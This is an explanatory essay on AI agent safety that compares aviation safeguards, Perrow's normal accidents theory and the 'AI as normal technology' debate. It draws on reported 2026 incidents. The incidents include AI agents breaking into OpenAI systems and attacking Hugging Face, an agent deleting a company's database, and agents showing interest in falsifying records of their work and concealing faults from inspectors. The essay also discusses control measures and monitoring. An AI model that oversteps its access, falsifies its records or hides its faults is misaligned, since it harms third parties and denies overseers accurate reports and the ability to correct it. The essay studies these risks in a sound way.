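Aviation is the best example of what safeguards can achieve. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airliners are still just as capable of killing people, so the hazard remained while the risk fell to about a fortieth of its earlier level. Regulators certify each design before passengers fly in it, flight recorders preserve the evidence of a crash, investigators publish the causes, and crews can report near misses in confidence.

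The system still has lapses. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a false reading led to a crash that killed 189 people. Every 737 MAX in service had the same software, so the crash was evidence about all of them, but the authorities were slow to act on it. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet only after another false reading led to a crash that killed 157 people five months later.

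Aviation's methods are harder to apply to AI agents. An airliner does one job, under conditions its designers can describe, and its design may stay in service for decades. Barrett and colleagues observe that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where accidents come from broken parts and the system doesn't learn or adapt. An airliner also behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, whereas some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed interest in falsifying records of their work.

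Concealment is not new, since Leeson also hid what he was doing, and neither are faults shared by every copy of a machine. But safeguards for people largely assume that people act slowly and won't all fail together, while safeguards for machines largely assume that a machine won't conceal its faults from inspectors. An AI agent can violate all of these assumptions, so builders can't simply adopt either set of safeguards.

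### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that safeguards could ever be enough for some kinds of system. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) was partly a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania five years earlier. He called an accident "normal" if it followed from the way the whole system was organised, even if it was rare. His theory applies to hazardous systems that meet two conditions:

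- Their parts interact in complex ways, so that small faults combine in sequences that nobody planned and the operators can't understand at the time.
- The parts are tightly coupled, so that one event leads directly to the next with little slack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes slack as time, visibility and opportunity for people to intervene.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water. Given these readings, the operators reasonably cut back the emergency water supply, which the reactor badly needed.

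Perrow thought both conditions were necessary. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to understand. A university is complex, but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to deal with a surprise before it becomes a disaster. In a system that meets both conditions, extra safeguards can make matters worse, because each new alarm or backup can interact with the other parts. Reorganising doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse.

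There are two reasons not to read too much into the theory. The first is that it is hard to test. It has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it sets no time by which an "inevitable" accident should happen, so a plant that has run safely for 40 years doesn't refute it. The second is that Perrow himself applied it sparingly. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he thought the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger involved serious failures of management and were not inevitable results of the technology.

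By that standard, much of the Hugging Face attack was a failure of management, because OpenAI restarted its experiments after agents had already broken into one of its own systems. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, and not on the test environment and management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. But the attack also had some features of a normal accident. The agents had unsolvable tasks, a way to communicate and a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would mark them, and these together caused an attack that none of them would have caused alone.

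#### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators replied to Perrow by studying how some organisations manage dangerous technology with few accidents, when they ought to have had more. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes this work on what the researchers called high-reliability organisations. People in these organisations worry constantly about failure, treat near misses as evidence of hidden faults, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, officers run routine work through a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can halt a landing. This partly answers the dilemma about central control, because authority can move as the situation changes.

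The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory explained the record better. The theories conflict less than their supporters suggest, since careful organisations can make accidents much rarer without making them impossible. Making accidents rarer is reassuring if one would kill a few hundred people, but not if nobody would recover from it.

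#### Which conditions do AI agents meet?

AI agents clearly meet the first condition when they work in groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a study of 1,642 records from multi-agent systems that found 14 kinds of failure. Some came from the system's design, others from how the agents worked together or from poor checking of the result. An unchecked error can pass from one agent to the next, so testing each agent separately does not replace testing the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that designers would probably have redesigned the system to prevent such a failure if they had foreseen it.

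Whether agents are tightly coupled depends on how people use them. An agent that drafts a report for someone to read next week leaves plenty of slack, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database left almost none. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Matthijs Maas's 2018 argument that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its builders compete and have aims other than safety. The book suggests remedies, including limits on an AI system's autonomy and speed and on how far people build it into important services. Perrow's theory is therefore a reason for builders to add delays and reversible steps rather than a reason to reject every machine with initiative, although customers often buy agents to get rid of delays.

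AI companies still fall far short of the carrier crew. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a security alarm. Carrier crews also get good at their work by repeating similar operations thousands of times, while AI companies keep changing the models they have to control. And an agent that notices a hazard may not report it, so a company can't rely on its agents to call a halt.

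### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but left people in control. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

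Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that control need not depend on a system's goals. They would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. People who fear superintelligence expect AI to become more capable, gain power through its capabilities, and then escape control. They often take that power for granted and try to ensure that a powerful system has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to safeguards that builders can use: giving a system only the access its job requires, making its actions reversible, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and monitoring it with simpler, more reliable AI systems. They put little faith in having a person approve every action, because the person tends to start approving without checking. Yan's experiment supports them, since users approved much of the overreach they were asked about.

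They also argue that society will adopt AI slowly enough to learn from its failures. Electric dynamos were widespread for nearly 40 years before factories benefited fully, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because each stage had to be safe enough before the next could begin. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

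Companies sometimes sacrifice safety to compete, as they did in the steamboat, mining and early aviation industries. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to companies passing the cost of accidents on to others, and say that regulation stopped companies in those industries from sacrificing safety by making them bear the cost themselves.

#### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reconsider their position. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't regard control as a solved problem, since agents keep getting more capable. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI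 could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a company releases a model.

The last of these mistakes weakens their argument most, because slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until they are adopted. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even if hospitals and banks take years to adopt a company's systems, the company can run tens of thousands of agents in its own tests in the meantime.

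The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, had already criticised the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals may spend years evaluating an official AI tool, but in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors said they already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group also thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most, and that little stops AI companies from using their own models immediately.

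The group accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people more time. It doubts that control alone can contain a far more capable system. In computer security, by comparison, a good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency expecting an attack from another agency also has to worry about its own staff's loyalty. Similarly, builders of very capable systems would have to care about those systems' goals.

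The evidence from 2026 partly fits both views. The July attack succeeded because of weaknesses that OpenAI could have fixed, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited capabilities, as the AI Futures Project would expect at this stage. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. That now looks too cautious, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answers. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude after other mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years.

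Both sides agree that much depends on whether AI can take over AI research and speed up its own improvement. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Kapoor and Narayanan now test for it. With a colleague, they report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests that those agents could not yet do open-ended research. This was a first result, and models are improving quickly. METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such a breakthrough would happen inside an AI company, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it.

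### Failures that people survive and notice

Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in how the 2026 incidents became public. At the time, the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. If AI continues to develop gradually, people should get more such warnings before anything much worse happens.

But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and notice it. Suppose people notice 100 small failures for every catastrophe, and the events come in random order. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first warning is 1 in 101. If agents become better at concealment and people notice only 10 small failures per catastrophe, the chance rises to 1 in 11, even though catastrophes are no more frequent. One warning may also not be enough, as happened with the 737 MAX. If people need five warnings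 before they fix the problem, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 5% in the first case and 38% in the second. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how much learning by trial and error depends on detection.

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the attack on Hugging Face had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The attack was also hard to understand. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company only later traced the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A company that stopped at the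 first diagnosis might have repaired its network without changing the models' behaviour.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody has yet seen. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might reveal that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic for similar reasons, and that waiting for certainty can mean acting too late. This is a fair warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor do want precautions in the meantime. They support early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of failures, all of which would help people notice small failures in time.

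Some of this reporting has begun voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Other builders can learn from these reports, as aviation learned a great deal from reports of near misses. But a company can report only what it has detected its own agents doing.
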